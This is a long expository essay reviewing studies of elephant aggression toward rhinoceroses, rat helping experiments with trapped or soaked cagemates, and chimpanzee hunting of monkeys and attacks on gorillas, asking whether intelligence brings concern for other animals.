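The killers were young males orphaned when rangers shot their families in Kruger National Park to reduce elephant numbers. The reserves took them in without any older bulls. Male elephants periodically enter musth, a state of high testosterone and aggression in which they compete for mates. They normally first enter it at about 28, but some of these males did so at 18. *Risk and Ethical Concerns of Hunting Male Elephant* lists only 17 independent young males, aged 18 to 25, among 93 elephants at Pilanesberg in 1998. Slotow and colleagues think at least four elephants did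 the killing at Hluhluwe-Umfolozi, so the deaths do not show what most young males would do.

Early in 1998, managers brought six older bulls from Kruger to Pilanesberg. The older bulls suppressed musth in the young ones, and the killing of rhinoceroses stopped. Managers had also been shooting suspected killers there, but that had stopped the deaths only until the next young male came into musth. At Hluhluwe-Umfolozi, elephants killed 21 rhinoceroses in the last seven months of 1999. Managers brought in ten older bulls in May 2000, and between September 2000 and October 2001 elephants killed only two more. Neither park had a comparison group, but the same result in both makes coincidence unlikely.

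When the older bulls arrived, the young males' hormones and company changed, and this was enough to stop most of the killing. The young males did not become more intelligent, which supports the neutral view that intelligence does not determine whether an animal does harm.

Someone who thinks that intelligence normally brings concern could reply that these elephants lacked sympathy because they had lost their mothers and had a violent childhood. Time's *YOUNG, SINGLE AND OUT OF CONTROL* reports a similar suspicion that stress had turned rough play, such as throwing sticks at rhinoceroses, into violence. Early loss may well have contributed. But the killing stopped even though the older bulls could not undo that loss, which suggests that musth was the more immediate cause.

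A later study of 281 male elephants in Botswana fits this explanation. The University of Exeter's *Wise old elephants keep the young calm* reports that the elephants were more aggressive towards vehicles, livestock and other species when fewer older males were nearby, and that adolescents were more fearful when alone. The researchers suggest that older bulls either make young ones feel safer or stop them from attacking. Either effect would protect rhinoceroses, even if the elephants didn't care whether they suffered.

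## Do rats free trapped companions out of concern?

Most reports of apes and whales helping other species are anecdotes that people chose to report because they found them notable. With rats, an experimenter can trap the same animal every day and also record each time its companion does nothing. These experiments test whether rats help other rats, so they bear on the hypothesis only indirectly. But if rats will work to end another rat's distress for that rat's sake, wanting to help does not require great intelligence.

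### The trapped-cagemate experiment

In *Helping a cagemate in need*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011) shut a rat in a narrow plastic tube called a restrainer and let its cagemate roam outside. The free rat could release the trapped one by tipping over a weighted door, which nobody had trained it to do.

The same laboratory described the procedure in more detail in a follow-up, *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience* (Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues, 2014). Two rats live together for at least two weeks. They then spend five days getting used to the experimenters, and on the last three they also spend half an hour together in the arena, a clear plastic box 50 centimetres square. For the test, the experimenter puts the tube in the middle of the arena. The tube is 25 centimetres long and less than 9 wide, with slits through which the rats can smell and touch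 each other.

The free rat has 40 minutes to open the door. If it fails, the experimenter opens the door halfway, because rats that repeatedly fail may stop trying. Both rats then stay in the arena until the hour is up. The experimenter runs one session a day for 12 days. A rat counts as an "opener" if it opens the door without help at least three times, including on two consecutive days.

In 2011 the team compared a trapped cagemate with three control conditions:

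| What the free rat found | Rats tested | Openers |
|---|---|---|
| Cagemate trapped in the tube | 30 | 23 |
| Empty tube | 20 | 2 |
| Toy rat in the tube | 8 | 1 |
| Empty tube, with a cagemate loose behind a perforated screen | 12 | 2 |

Rats with a trapped cagemate took about seven days on average to learn to open the door. At first they tipped it in various ways and froze when it fell. From the sixth day they consistently opened it with their heads and no longer froze, so they evidently expected it to open.

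The trapped rats seemed to be under stress. Alarm calls occurred in about 15 per cent of recorded samples when a rat was trapped, compared with 3 to 5 per cent when the tube was empty or held a toy. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues thought the calls were too infrequent for the free rats to be opening the door just to stop them. They concluded that the free rats acted to end distress, "either their own or that of the trapped rat", though only acting to end the trapped rat's distress would be concern.

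All six females became openers, but only 17 of the 24 males did. In National Geographic's *Empathic rats spring each other from jail*, de Waal traces the behaviour to maternal care, which might explain why females seem more empathic. Six females are too few to show a difference in how many rats help, because all six would become openers by chance about one time in six even if sex made no difference. The females did open the door faster.

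### Chocolate, and release into a separate space

A rat that frees its cagemate also gains a companion, so the team tested whether rats would open the door without that reward. Twelve rats first went through the ordinary 12-day test. The team dropped three that had not opened the door on any of the last three days. It then tested the other nine in an arena where opening the door released the trapped rat into a separate space.

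For 29 days, five of these rats had a cagemate in the tube and four had an empty one. The groups then swapped conditions for 27 days. The rats went on freeing their cagemates but eventually stopped opening the empty tube. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues concluded that rats can help without expecting immediate contact.

Another nine rats could open two tubes, one holding a cagemate and the other holding five chocolate chips. From the sixth day they opened both about equally quickly. They could have eaten all the chips, but in 52 per cent of trials the freed cagemate got some. The rats that opened the tubes ate 3.5 chips on average, compared with 4.8 when the other tube was empty.

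"Sharing" may be too strong a word, because the freed companion could take chocolate for itself, and a rat busy with its companion may eat more slowly. But the free rats could have finished the chocolate before opening the companion's tube, and often they did not.

In the original experiment, the rats had not been deprived of food, and they were no quicker to free a trapped cagemate than to reach chocolate. Ruhr University Bochum's *How Empathetic Rats Are* (2026) inaccurately describes a hungry rat that freed its companion first and then shared the chocolate.

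### Rats help the kinds of rat they have lived with

The 2014 experiments tested whether rats help strangers. The free rats were all albino males. The trapped males were either albino or black and white "hooded" rats, a different strain of the same species.

| Free rat's experience | Trapped rat | Openers |
|---|---|---|
| Lived only with albino rats | Albino cagemate | 6 of 8 |
| Lived only with albino rats | Albino strangers | 10 of 12 |
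| Lived only with albino rats | Hooded strangers | 4 of 16 |
| Was living with a hooded rat | That hooded cagemate | 5 of 7 |
| Had lived with one hooded rat for about two weeks | Other hooded rats, all strangers | 8 of 12 |
| Grew up in a hooded family | Hooded strangers | 5 of 8 |
| Grew up in a hooded family | Albino strangers | 1 of 8 |

Rats helped strangers as readily as cagemates if the strangers were of a familiar strain. About two weeks with a single hooded rat was enough to make most rats help other hooded rats. With one exception, albino rats that had grown up among hooded rats did not help their own strain, so relatedness alone did not make them help. The exception had spent longer with albino littermates than any other rat in its group, and was the only one that had been with them after its eyes opened.

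These groups are small, and the fostered rats were more anxious and slower to learn. Rats that did not become openers also fought more with the trapped rat after its release. Some of these rats may have left a strange rat in the tube because they were wary of it, even if they noticed its distress. Still, the result contradicts Ruhr University Bochum's statement that rats never help rats they have not met.

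### Rescuing a rat from water

In *Rats demonstrate helping behavior toward a soaked conspecific* (2015), Sato, Tan and colleagues replaced the tube with a pool of water 4.5 centimetres deep. A rat on dry ground could open a round door in a transparent partition to let its wet cagemate through. Nine of ten rats learned to do this over 12 daily five-minute sessions. They were slower to open the door when the pool held only water, when it held neither water nor a rat, or when a toy rat replaced the cagemate.

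In the most useful control, the cagemate was on dry ground behind the same kind of door. Only one of eight rats opened the door in this condition, and it did not do so reliably. A rat that only wanted company should have opened the door for a dry cagemate too.

When the rats swapped roles, those that had been in the pool learned to open the door faster than the first helpers had. Sato and colleagues thought that having been soaked might have increased the rats' empathy. But these rats had also spent up to 12 sessions watching a cagemate work the door.

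Bernal-Gamboa, Hernández and colleagues (2021), in *Helping Behavior in Rats May Be Facilitated by Social Learning*, found that rats freed cagemates far more often when they already knew about the door. In the first experiment, no rat learned to free a soaked cagemate, even if it had been soaked itself. The team then gave eight other rats five days to get used to the box, and on three of those days an experimenter opened the door three times. By the last session, these rats freed their cagemates an average of 8.5 times in five minutes, compared with 1.1 times for rats without this preparation. The team had also used a different strain, kept its rats in groups of four and left the handle off the door, so several things could explain why the first attempt failed.

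Sato and colleagues also let rats choose between a door to a soaked cagemate and a door to chocolate cereal. Rats that had learned to open doors by freeing a cagemate chose the cagemate first in 78 per cent of trials. Rats that had learned by getting cereal did so in 48 per cent. The second figure is a better guide to what rats prefer because a habit of helping doesn't inflate it. It suggests that these rats, which were not hungry, valued freeing a cagemate and getting cereal about equally.

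### Do the rats only want company?

Rats like to be close to other rats, and American University's *Are Rats Empathetic?* argues that researchers may have mistaken this for empathy. The psychologist Alan Silberberg and his colleagues tested this in 2014 by changing the order of the 2011 conditions. All the rats in the original separated test had already spent 12 days learning that opening the door brought them a companion, so they might have kept opening it out of habit.

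Silberberg's rats began with the separated version, in which opening the door did not let the trapped rat join them. Over the sessions, they opened the door less often and took longer to do so. Once the door released the trapped rat into their own space, they learned to open it quickly. When the experimenters separated the rats again, the free rats kept opening the door for 27 more sessions. A habit first rewarded with company could therefore last about as long as the helping in the original test.

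Unexpectedly, the trapped rats often went back into the tube after some sessions. Silberberg and his colleagues suggested that a trapped rat leaves at first because the tube is new and frightening, and that once this fear fades, both rats mostly want company.

Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues found that their rats stopped opening the tube when it was empty, which rules out a habit of opening any tube. But the sight and smell of a trapped cagemate may have reminded the rats of times when opening the door had brought company. A habit triggered by this cue would persist while the cagemate was there and fade when it was gone.

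In later studies, rats have not always stopped opening the tube when it was empty. *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?* reports that rats that had freed a companion many times kept opening the empty tube. The researchers think a trapped rat prompts another to learn to open the tube, and that this learning then helps keep the behavior going. They did not find that a desire for company was a key motive.

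In *Female rats release a trapped cagemate following shaping of the door opening*, Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019) first taught rats to open the tube for food. Twelve of 14 then freed a trapped cagemate on the first trial. The rats opened the tube faster when it held a cagemate than when it was empty, and fastest when it held food. The rats in the 2011 experiment probably spent most of the week they needed learning how the door worked, so the delay is weak evidence of how much they wanted to help. Blystad and colleagues acknowledge that their own experiment could not distinguish concern from a wish for company.

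In 2021, Heslin and Brown, two other critics, let 19 rats choose among three chambers in each of 24 sessions. One chamber held a rat trapped in a tube, which the experimenter opened as soon as the test rat entered. Another held an unrestrained rat, and the third was empty. The test rat could make contact with either rat through a perforated divider.

| Chamber chosen | Sessions 1–12 | Sessions 13–24 |
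|---|---|---|
| Unrestrained rat | 48% | 41% |
| Restrained rat | 30% | 27% |
| Empty | 23% | 32% |

The rats preferred the unrestrained rat throughout, although they should have chosen the restrained one most often if they had mainly wanted to end another rat's distress. But a desire for company does not easily explain the later sessions, when the rats chose a chamber with another rat in it no more often than they would have at random. The rats also had to learn that entering a chamber caused the release, since an experimenter opened the tube for them. Some may simply have avoided a stressed animal.

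### Helping when the rats cannot meet

A better test of the company explanation is to prevent contact from the start. *Neuronal, affective, and sensory correlates of targeted helping behavior* describes a box with three compartments. One rat stands in 10 centimetres of water, and another, on a dry platform, can pull a chain to open a door. The wet rat then escapes into the third compartment, away from its helper. The rats have 20 trials in this box over ten days, so the helper can learn the task without company as a reward.

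According to *O Sister, Where Art Thou?*, a review of rescue in ants that also covers some of the rat work, rats freed a soaked companion from such a box even when they could not meet it afterward. Cox and Reichel, who ran the experiment, also found that rats worked harder to free a companion when the release brought the two together. The prospect of company is evidently part of the rats' motive, but not all of it.

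Other experiments also make familiarity with one particular rat an unlikely explanation. In *The entactogen MDMA (3,4-methylenedioxymethamphetamine, “Ecstasy”) disrupts helping behaviour*, a 2026 study of 67 pairs, each helper faced a different soaked rat every day. The main finding was that MDMA disrupted helping. People take the drug partly because it makes them feel more sociable, so this is weak evidence against the idea that helpers are only looking for company. But a drug can disrupt a learned task in many ways.

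### Is the trapped rat distressed?

Letting a rat out of a tube is little evidence of concern if being in the tube does not distress the trapped rat. Hachiga and colleagues locked rats for ten minutes in the type of tube used in 2011, let them out, and found that they would press a lever to get back in. Rats burrow, and a tube resembles a tunnel.

A systematic replication in *Animal Cognition* in 2024 tested this with hamsters as well as rats. The researchers locked rats in a tube for most of four 20-minute sessions, then left the tube open in the fifth. The rats still spent more time in and near it than expected by chance, and the researchers concluded that the tube did not seem to distress the rats.

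The hamster results are less reassuring, because being locked in a tube seems to have made it much less attractive to the animals, though they did not avoid it altogether. A camera photographed each hamster 120 times during a session. Hamsters that had never been locked in the tube were inside it in about 48 photographs on average, compared with only eight for those locked in during four earlier sessions. A burrowing animal may like having a tunnel to enter but still dislike being unable to leave.

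When a tube clearly does distress the trapped rat, other rats may not help at all. Kalamari and colleagues reported in 2021 that they had first used a much smaller cylinder, in which the trapped rats could not turn round. These rats struggled, urinated and defecated. The free rats never pressed the lever to release them and kept away from the cylinder.

Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues hold that an animal overwhelmed by another's distress may be unable to act, which could explain a rat's failure to help. But if empathy explains why rats help when distress is mild, and too much empathy explains why they don't when it is severe, the theory can fit almost any result. Its defenders would need to say in advance how much distress should prompt help and how much should prevent it.

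The water experiments are less open to this objection. In Sato and colleagues' test, rats that could move freely between a pool and dry ground spent far less than half their time in the water. These rats plainly preferred to be dry, which counts against critics' suggestion that rats find water rewarding.

### Relief for whom?

A rat that is upset by a trapped companion's distress may free it to end its own discomfort. In *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Shan and colleagues (2016) gave rats midazolam, a drug that reduces anxiety. These rats were less likely to free a trapped companion, but they would still open a tube to get chocolate, so the drug had not made them unable to do the task. It seems a rat must be somewhat upset itself before it will help.

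Both concern and self-soothing could produce that result. To tell them apart, Carvalheiro and colleagues ran an experiment in 2019 that gave some helpers a way to escape. These rats helped less often and more slowly than rats that could not leave, which is what we would expect if rats help to soothe themselves.

The escape route also led away from a brightly lit arena, which rats dislike, so some may have left to avoid the light rather than their companion. Even so, this is the strongest evidence that relief for the helper is part of the motive. *An Empirical Study on the Motivation of Helping Behavior in Rodents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2023) similarly found that relief of the helper's own distress encouraged helping, as did earlier social contact, but that having been trapped before did not make a rat more helpful.

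Rats therefore do more than catch another rat's distress, because they learn an action that ends it. It is still uncertain whether they do this for the other rat's sake. A decisive experiment would combine controls from several of these studies. The rats would learn the task in a divided box that kept them apart even after the release, and the helper would have a dark, comfortable refuge where it could not see, hear or smell the victim. If helpers left that refuge to free a soaked companion but not a dry one, a desire for company or for relief from the victim's distress would not easily explain it.

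### Why some rats help and others do not

About a quarter of the rats in the 2011 experiment never became openers. Openers tended to be bolder. In a test before the experiment, they were quicker to approach the edge of a half-opened cage. A timid rat might be just as troubled by its cagemate's situation and still not approach the tube.

Other rats' behaviour also affects whether a rat helps. Havlik and colleagues reported in 2020 that a rat was less likely to free a trapped companion if the bystanders had received midazolam and did nothing to help. People likewise often fail to step in when others stand by. Undrugged bystanders made a rat more likely to help, and groups of two or three helped more than their separate efforts would predict. Drugged bystanders made little difference if they were from an unfamiliar strain.

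Brain studies by Jocelyn Breton, Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues suggest that the difference between helping and not helping arises in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward and motivation. In work from 2021, many of the same regions of a free rat's brain became active whether or not the trapped rat's strain was familiar. These included parts of the cortex that also respond to others' distress in humans. But the nucleus accumbens was more active when the trapped rat was of the free rat's own strain, and its activity rose with the amount of helping.

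They later compared rats that freed a cagemate with rats that did not. The helpers had friendlier contact with their cagemates and more oxytocin receptors in the nucleus accumbens. This fits the caregiving view, since oxytocin also plays a part in parental care. It does not settle the dispute about motive, because the same area would be active if the rat wanted company. But it supports the distinction between noticing distress and wanting to do something about it. The rats seem to have noticed the distress of unfamiliar rats without wanting to help them.

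### Newen's model of empathy

Newen and his co-authors think it is a mistake to ask whether rats have empathy or lack it. They instead rate animals on five dimensions: registering another's emotion, registering its situation, taking its perspective, behaving flexibly, and coordinating with others. The score for each dimension is the average of four or five abilities, each rated 0 if absent, 2 if weakly present and 4 if strongly present. Humans score 4 on all five dimensions, and the table gives the scores for the other groups.

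| | Rats and mice | Dogs and wolves | Crow family | Great apes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Another's emotion** | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| **Another's situation** | 1.2 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| **Perspective-taking** | 0.4 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| **Flexibility** | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| **Social coordination** | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.0 |

Newen concludes that rats are capable of a kind of empathy that relies on registering emotions and simple situations. Rats should therefore respond less appropriately than humans when the right help depends on what another individual knows or wants. The scores also pose a problem for de Waal's layered model, which groups perspective-taking with targeted helping. If freeing a trapped rat is targeted helping, rats do it while showing almost no sign of perspective-taking.

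Some of the low scores reflect a lack of research. Rats, for example, get 0 for registering what others prefer because there is no evidence yet that they can. Newen argues that a selfish wish for company would not explain why a rat frees its cagemate first and shares food afterwards. But that order comes from an adapted version of the chocolate test, and the real rats showed no preference for freeing the cagemate first.

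More importantly, the model does not measure concern. Newen's account of human empathy includes caring about the other individual. Because researchers cannot ask animals whether they care, the model uses flexibility and social coordination instead. A rat can score well for reversing a learned rule, or for working with a partner to get food, without caring about another animal.

This also makes the model unsuitable for testing whether intelligence brings concern. Tool use, problem solving and self-control are standard signs of intelligence, and they all raise an animal's score, so a clever species would tend to get a richer "empathy profile" even if it were indifferent to suffering. The model is more useful for predicting how well a species could help if it wanted to.

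### Would a rat help another species?

The experiments described so far all used a rat as the victim. *In search of prosociality in rodents*, a review of 80 studies, found that 37 used helping tasks, which it defines as tasks where a rodent can benefit or help a "congener", an animal of its own kind. This definition excludes help for another species.

Laleh Quinn and colleagues reported in *When Rats Rescue Robots* (2018) that rats sometimes released small trapped robots, and did so more often when the robot had behaved helpfully towards them. The rats may have treated the robots as social partners, but a robot has no distress to relieve, so releasing a trapped companion is not necessarily a response to suffering.

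If living with one hooded rat makes an albino rat willing to help other hooded rats, as the strain experiments suggest, then growing up with a mouse might make a rat willing to help other mice. But two strains of rat have the same calls and postures and smell much the same, while a mouse differs in all of these. A rat might therefore find a mouse's distress harder to recognise, or not be distressed by it.

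Some rats kill mice, and this behaviour is well studied. Pierre Karli reported in 1956 that about 70 per cent of wild Norway rats killed a mouse placed in their cage, compared with about 12 per cent of laboratory rats. Wild and laboratory rats are the same species, and breeding and experience are much more likely to explain such a large difference than intelligence is. Rats may also eat the mice they kill, so some of this killing is ordinary predation.

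Victor Denenberg and colleagues reported in 1968 that rats that had lived with mice when young did not kill them later. This effect of early contact resembles the effect of familiarity on helping, and it required no change in the rats' intelligence. But the rats may simply not have seen mice as prey, and a rat can spare a mouse without any interest in its welfare.

Experimenters could combine the two lines of research by trapping a mouse instead of a rat. They would compare rats raised with mice to rats raised without them, and include an empty tube and an untrapped mouse as controls. They would also need to release the mouse where the rat could not reach it, because a rat that opened the door might be trying to attack the mouse rather than free it. Myer and White found in 1965 that mouse-killing rats would learn which arm of a maze to enter for the chance to attack a mouse.

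## How chimpanzees treat the monkeys they hunt

A chimpanzee that kills a monkey may be hungry, like a rat that kills a mouse. But chimpanzees are much better than rats at predicting what another animal will do, and they can help other species. For example, they have handed sticks to people who could not reach them. If intelligence makes animals care more about other species, a monkey's screams should have some effect on the chimpanzee that has caught it.

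### A red colobus hunt

Newton-Fisher (2007) reports in *Chimpanzee Hunting Behavior* that every chimpanzee population studied so far hunts, and that chimpanzees target at least 40 vertebrate species. Where red colobus monkeys live in the same forest, they are usually the main prey. An adult male East African red colobus weighs up to 13 kilograms, and chimpanzees catch prey weighing up to about 20 kilograms.

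Most hunts begin when chimpanzees come across monkeys by chance, though some parties search for them. *Hunting of mammals by central chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes)* describes the usual sequence at Loango National Park in Gabon. The chimpanzees fall silent and walk quickly towards the prey. One or two climb the tree while the others sit below and watch. Just before the chase, one hunter often gives a short, loud call. Some of the chimpanzees on the ground then climb up to join in.

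The hunters are mostly male. At Ngogo, in Uganda's Kibale National Park, adult and adolescent males made 98.8 per cent of the kills recorded between 1995 and 2000. Going first is dangerous, because male red colobus mob and attack the chimpanzee that climbs towards them. McAuliffe, Wrangham and colleagues (2015), in *When cooperation begets cooperation*, describe two males at Kanyawara, also in Kibale, that were much more willing than the rest to start a hunt, and hunts rarely took place without them.

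Chimpanzees kill the monkeys they catch by biting them, disembowelling them or tearing them apart. At Gombe in Tanzania, most of the victims are young, and some hunters snatch infants from their mothers. At Taï in Ivory Coast, where the monkeys are smaller, about half of the victims are adults.

The chimpanzees commonly eat the whole animal, including the skin and bones. Others crowd round the one holding the carcass, begging or trying to pull pieces off. In East Africa, a male with a carcass tends to share the meat with his allies and with particular females. Researchers disagree about whether he gets sex in return. At Gombe, some males gave females meat only after mating with them, but at Ngogo sharing did not bring males more matings.

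### Do the hunters cooperate?

In the early 1970s, many scientists thought chimpanzees had to work together to catch monkeys. Busse's *Do Chimpanzees Hunt Cooperatively?* looks back on the study that challenged this, which covered 64 hunts at Gombe in 1973 and 1974. Lone males caught something in six of 19 attempts. Groups succeeded 56 per cent of the time, but each member's own chance of making a kill fell as the group grew. Ten times, a successful hunter immediately ran off with the carcass. Mike, an elderly, low-ranking male, took the meat at all five hunts where he was present.

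The evidence for cooperation comes mainly from Taï, where observers have described some chimpanzees driving monkeys through the canopy while others block their escape. Samuni, Preis and colleagues (2018), in *Reward of labor coordination and hunting success in wild chimpanzees*, recorded 143 hunts there. Lone hunters succeeded 16 per cent of the time and groups 61 per cent. Among the adults that begged for meat, 97 per cent of those that had hunted got some, compared with 70 per cent of those that had not. Hunters did not beg for longer or harass the meat's owner more often, so persistence does not explain their advantage.

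A group can succeed more often than a lone hunter without cooperating, because each extra hunter adds another chance of a catch. If one hunter succeeds with probability *p*, and *n* hunters each try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At Gombe, lone hunters succeeded 32 per cent of the time, so at least one of two independent hunters would succeed 54 per cent of the time, almost exactly what groups of two or more achieved. At Taï, lone hunters succeeded 16 per cent of the time, so at least one of three would succeed 41 per cent of the time, well below the 61 per cent that groups averaging about three hunters achieved.

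This suggests that hunters gain something from working together at Taï but not at Gombe. But the data include only about 20 lone hunts from each site, and chimpanzees may hunt alone only when success looks likely. Newton-Fisher, reviewing earlier data, concluded that groups at Taï also did better simply because they had more hunters.

The forest probably accounts for much of the difference, so there is no need to assume that Taï chimpanzees are cleverer or fonder of one another. Gombe's canopy is low and broken, so a lone chimpanzee can corner a monkey. One estimate put lone hunters' success rate there at 50 per cent after about seven minutes of hunting, compared with 13 per cent after 39 minutes under Taï's taller canopy.

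Reported success rates also depend on how hunts are recorded. *Variation in hunting behaviour in neighbouring chimpanzee communities in the Budongo forest* reports that chimpanzees in one Ugandan community succeeded in 90 per cent of hunts in the long-term records, but in only 42 per cent when a researcher followed individual chimpanzees and noted every sign of hunting. The long-term figure was higher because observers easily miss failed hunts.

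### What a hunt demands of intelligence

*The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans* describes group hunting by chimpanzees as almost certainly the most complex coordination of action in any non-human primate. A chimpanzee that blocks a route has to anticipate that a monkey will flee that way. One that waits on the ground has to hold back while others chase, and keep track of both the monkeys and the other hunters.

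But hunting in groups does not in itself require a large brain. Samuni and colleagues note that biologists have also reported cooperative hunting in lionfish. A chimpanzee could position itself well by watching where monkeys have escaped before, without thinking about what the other hunters intend. Chimpanzees' flexibility in hunting is better evidence of intelligence. At Taï, for example, they listen for the calls of Diana monkeys to find the colobus that often travel with them.

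Part of this skill is using the prey's fear. Chimpanzees at Gombe have rushed at adult bushpigs to panic them and then grabbed the piglets left behind. Newton-Fisher adds that chimpanzees may sometimes exploit monkeys' fear of the humans following the hunt. They could do this just by knowing that frightened animals scatter, without understanding fear as a feeling. But the neutral view of intelligence does predict that they would use fear this way.

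Animals that cooperate in hunting can also be indifferent to their prey. At Taï, chimpanzees had more oxytocin in their urine after hunting, and after searching for prey together, than at other times. Oxytocin helps animals bond with their young, and may therefore also help hold a hunting party together, but it evidently does not make the hunters gentle with colobus infants.

### The decline of red colobus at Ngogo

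At Ngogo, chimpanzees killed so many red colobus that the monkeys almost disappeared from the middle of their range. The community was the largest ever recorded, and its hunters were unusually successful. Over 57 days in 1998, they hunted 22 times, failed only four times, and killed 69 red colobus, a mangabey and a small antelope.

In *Primate Population Dynamics Over 32.9 Years at Ngogo, Kibale National Park, Uganda*, Lwanga, Struhsaker and colleagues (2011) compared censuses made along the same forest path between 1975 and 2007. They estimated that red colobus had declined by about 89 per cent and concluded that chimpanzees were the main cause. This seems to be the first documented case of one non-human primate reducing the population of another by hunting it.

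The researchers also considered disease and competition with other species, but judged both relatively unimportant. Competition seems unlikely because red colobus live mainly on leaves, while the monkeys that became more common, such as mangabeys, eat a lot of fruit. They also found no obvious change in the food supply. An epidemic might have killed many monkeys at once, but the survivors should then have multiplied, as red colobus have elsewhere in Kibale. In two areas where people had cleared the forest and chimpanzees hunted little, red colobus numbers came within 5 per cent of those in neighbouring old forest after 24 years.

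The chimpanzees' hunting record fits this explanation. They killed the most red colobus in 2002. From 1995 to 2014, they hunted red colobus less and less often and other prey more often, so their overall hunting rate did not change. There was less meat per chimpanzee, because hunts for other species produced fewer kills. When they met red colobus, they were as likely to hunt them as before. *Chimpanzee-red colobus encounter rates show a red colobus population decline* (2013) found that by 2012 such meetings had become rarer even at the edges of the chimpanzees' range, so the monkeys had not merely moved away from the census path.

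Red colobus had still not recovered by the end of 2021. *Primate population dynamics in Ngogo, Kibale National Park, Uganda* (Chapman, Angedakin and colleagues, 2023) divides 47 years of censuses into blocks of about 25 walks. Observers met between one and 54 red colobus groups per block. The chimpanzees now hunt red colobus mainly around the edges of their own territories and in their neighbours' territories. Black-and-white colobus may be declining too.

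The chimpanzees, meanwhile, increased steadily from 1998 to 2022, and the community reached about 200 before splitting in two. According to *Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (2026), members of one new group attacked the other 24 times over seven years, killing at least seven mature males and 17 infants. Scientific American's *Two hundred chimpanzees are embroiled in a 'civil war'* reports that another 14 adolescent or adult males disappeared from the attacked group. If these losses reduce hunting, red colobus may recover.

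*Influence of chimpanzee predation on the red colobus population at Ngogo* (2008) uses population models to show that the hunting was unsustainable, and concludes that chimpanzees hunt for the greatest benefit without regard for the consequences to their prey. That is true, but it is poor evidence about concern, because a chimpanzee cannot know that a population is shrinking. It can see and hear the monkey in its hands, so how it treats that monkey is better evidence.

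### Do hunters respond to a monkey's distress?

Chimpanzees have more choice about killing than killer whales do, so a chimpanzee troubled by a monkey's suffering could let the monkey go and eat figs instead. Fruit takes up 60 to 80 per cent of chimpanzees' feeding time, and meat does not appear critical to their survival or reproduction. The chimpanzees at Ngogo hunted more when fruit was plentiful, so they were not killing monkeys to avoid starvation.

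Chimpanzees still value meat, which is rich in protein and fat, and they compete for the smallest scraps. At Gombe, a community of 45 chimpanzees ate more than 500 kilograms of red colobus in 1992. People who would be upset to see a calf slaughtered also eat veal, so chimpanzees could want meat and still feel some concern for the monkeys they eat. How they behave once they have caught a monkey is better evidence of whether they do.

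Chimpanzees often leave monkeys alone, but this restraint depends on the danger and likely reward of hunting. At Kanyawara, the chance that a party would hunt rose from under 5 per cent with two males present to about 40 per cent with ten. The chimpanzees also hunted more readily when the monkeys had few escape routes, although trapped monkeys are presumably no less frightened.

Newton-Fisher's review covers 13 sites and mentions no chimpanzee that spared a captured monkey because it cried out. Chimpanzees at Gombe have discarded captured adult red colobus to chase younger ones. On three occasions, chimpanzees at Taï took a live red colobus from an eagle. Newton-Fisher counts this as a way of getting meat, though the first few seconds might have looked like a rescue.

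Chimpanzees do not seem to try to kill the monkeys they hunt quickly. A bite can kill a small monkey at once, but disembowelment may not, and a monkey can remain conscious for part of the time that chimpanzees are tearing it apart. This does not necessarily mean that they want it to suffer, since they hunt without weapons, several of them may be pulling at the same monkey, and a hunter that pauses may lose the meat.

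Researchers could study this further by using videos of hunts to measure how long each monkey takes to die and record what the hunter does when the monkey screams. If the screams troubled hunters, the hunters should sometimes let go, look away or kill the monkey sooner. A quick bite alone would be ambiguous, because it also stops the monkey from struggling and attracting rivals. If a hunter released a screaming infant when no rival was nearby and no adult colobus was attacking, that would be much harder to explain without concern.

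Some kills come closer to needless harm. At Taï, chimpanzees have eaten only part of an adult monkey and discarded the rest, and in Uganda's Budongo Forest a male killed an elephant shrew, took one bite and left the rest. Such cases seem to be exceptions. They suggest that the hunters cared little about the victim's life, though a hunter may also discover that it dislikes the taste only after the kill.

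### Gorillas in two forests

*Lethal coalitionary attacks of chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) on gorillas* (Southern, Deschner and Pika, 2021) gives the fullest account of how chimpanzees respond to a dying animal of another species, in this case a gorilla. It describes two attacks at Loango in 2019. In the preceding years, observers had seen the same chimpanzee community meet gorillas nine times, always peacefully, and twice the two species fed in the same tree.

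In the first attack, 18 chimpanzees met five gorillas while returning from a patrol into a neighbouring chimpanzee territory. The silverback, the group's adult male, knocked a young female chimpanzee into the air. About nine male chimpanzees and at least one female then surrounded him, jumping on and hitting him until he and the other gorillas retreated.

A few minutes later, observers saw an adult male, Littlegrey, sitting with a gorilla infant in front of him. The infant was making distress calls, and other chimpanzees came to inspect it. Littlegrey sniffed it, put it on the ground and hit it three times. Another male dragged it about three metres by one foot while it cried. An adolescent female, Clessia, then took it and held it in both hands while lying on her back. The infant fell silent 14 minutes after observers first saw the chimpanzees with it. Clessia sometimes played with the body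 and still had it when the observers left. They saw no chimpanzee eat it.

The infant was no threat and its calls were easy to hear, but the males still hurt it. Clessia kept hold of the infant until it fell silent. She may have been treating it as a baby, as the caregiving view would predict, or as something to play with.

In the second attack, the silverback fled and the chimpanzees surrounded the females in his group. One male pulled an infant from its mother's belly, but she snatched it back and escaped. The chimpanzees turned to another mother, and her infant was dead within minutes. A female chimpanzee ate most of it.

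Southern and colleagues doubt that either attack was an ordinary hunt. The chimpanzees were noisy from the start, and most lost interest as soon as the infant was dead. Both attacks happened when food was scarce and the two species were eating many of the same fruits, so the chimpanzees may have been driving off competitors. The attacks also resembled chimpanzees' attacks on neighbouring communities. Human observers may have played a part, because the gorillas were not used to people and the second silverback left soon after noticing the observers.

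Chimpanzees and gorillas have been much friendlier in the Goualougo Triangle, a forest in the Republic of the Congo. After about two decades of observation, Crickette Sanz and colleagues reported in 2022 that individual chimpanzees and gorillas there had social ties that lasted for years. The two species fed in the same trees, and young apes sought out familiar partners of the other species to play with.

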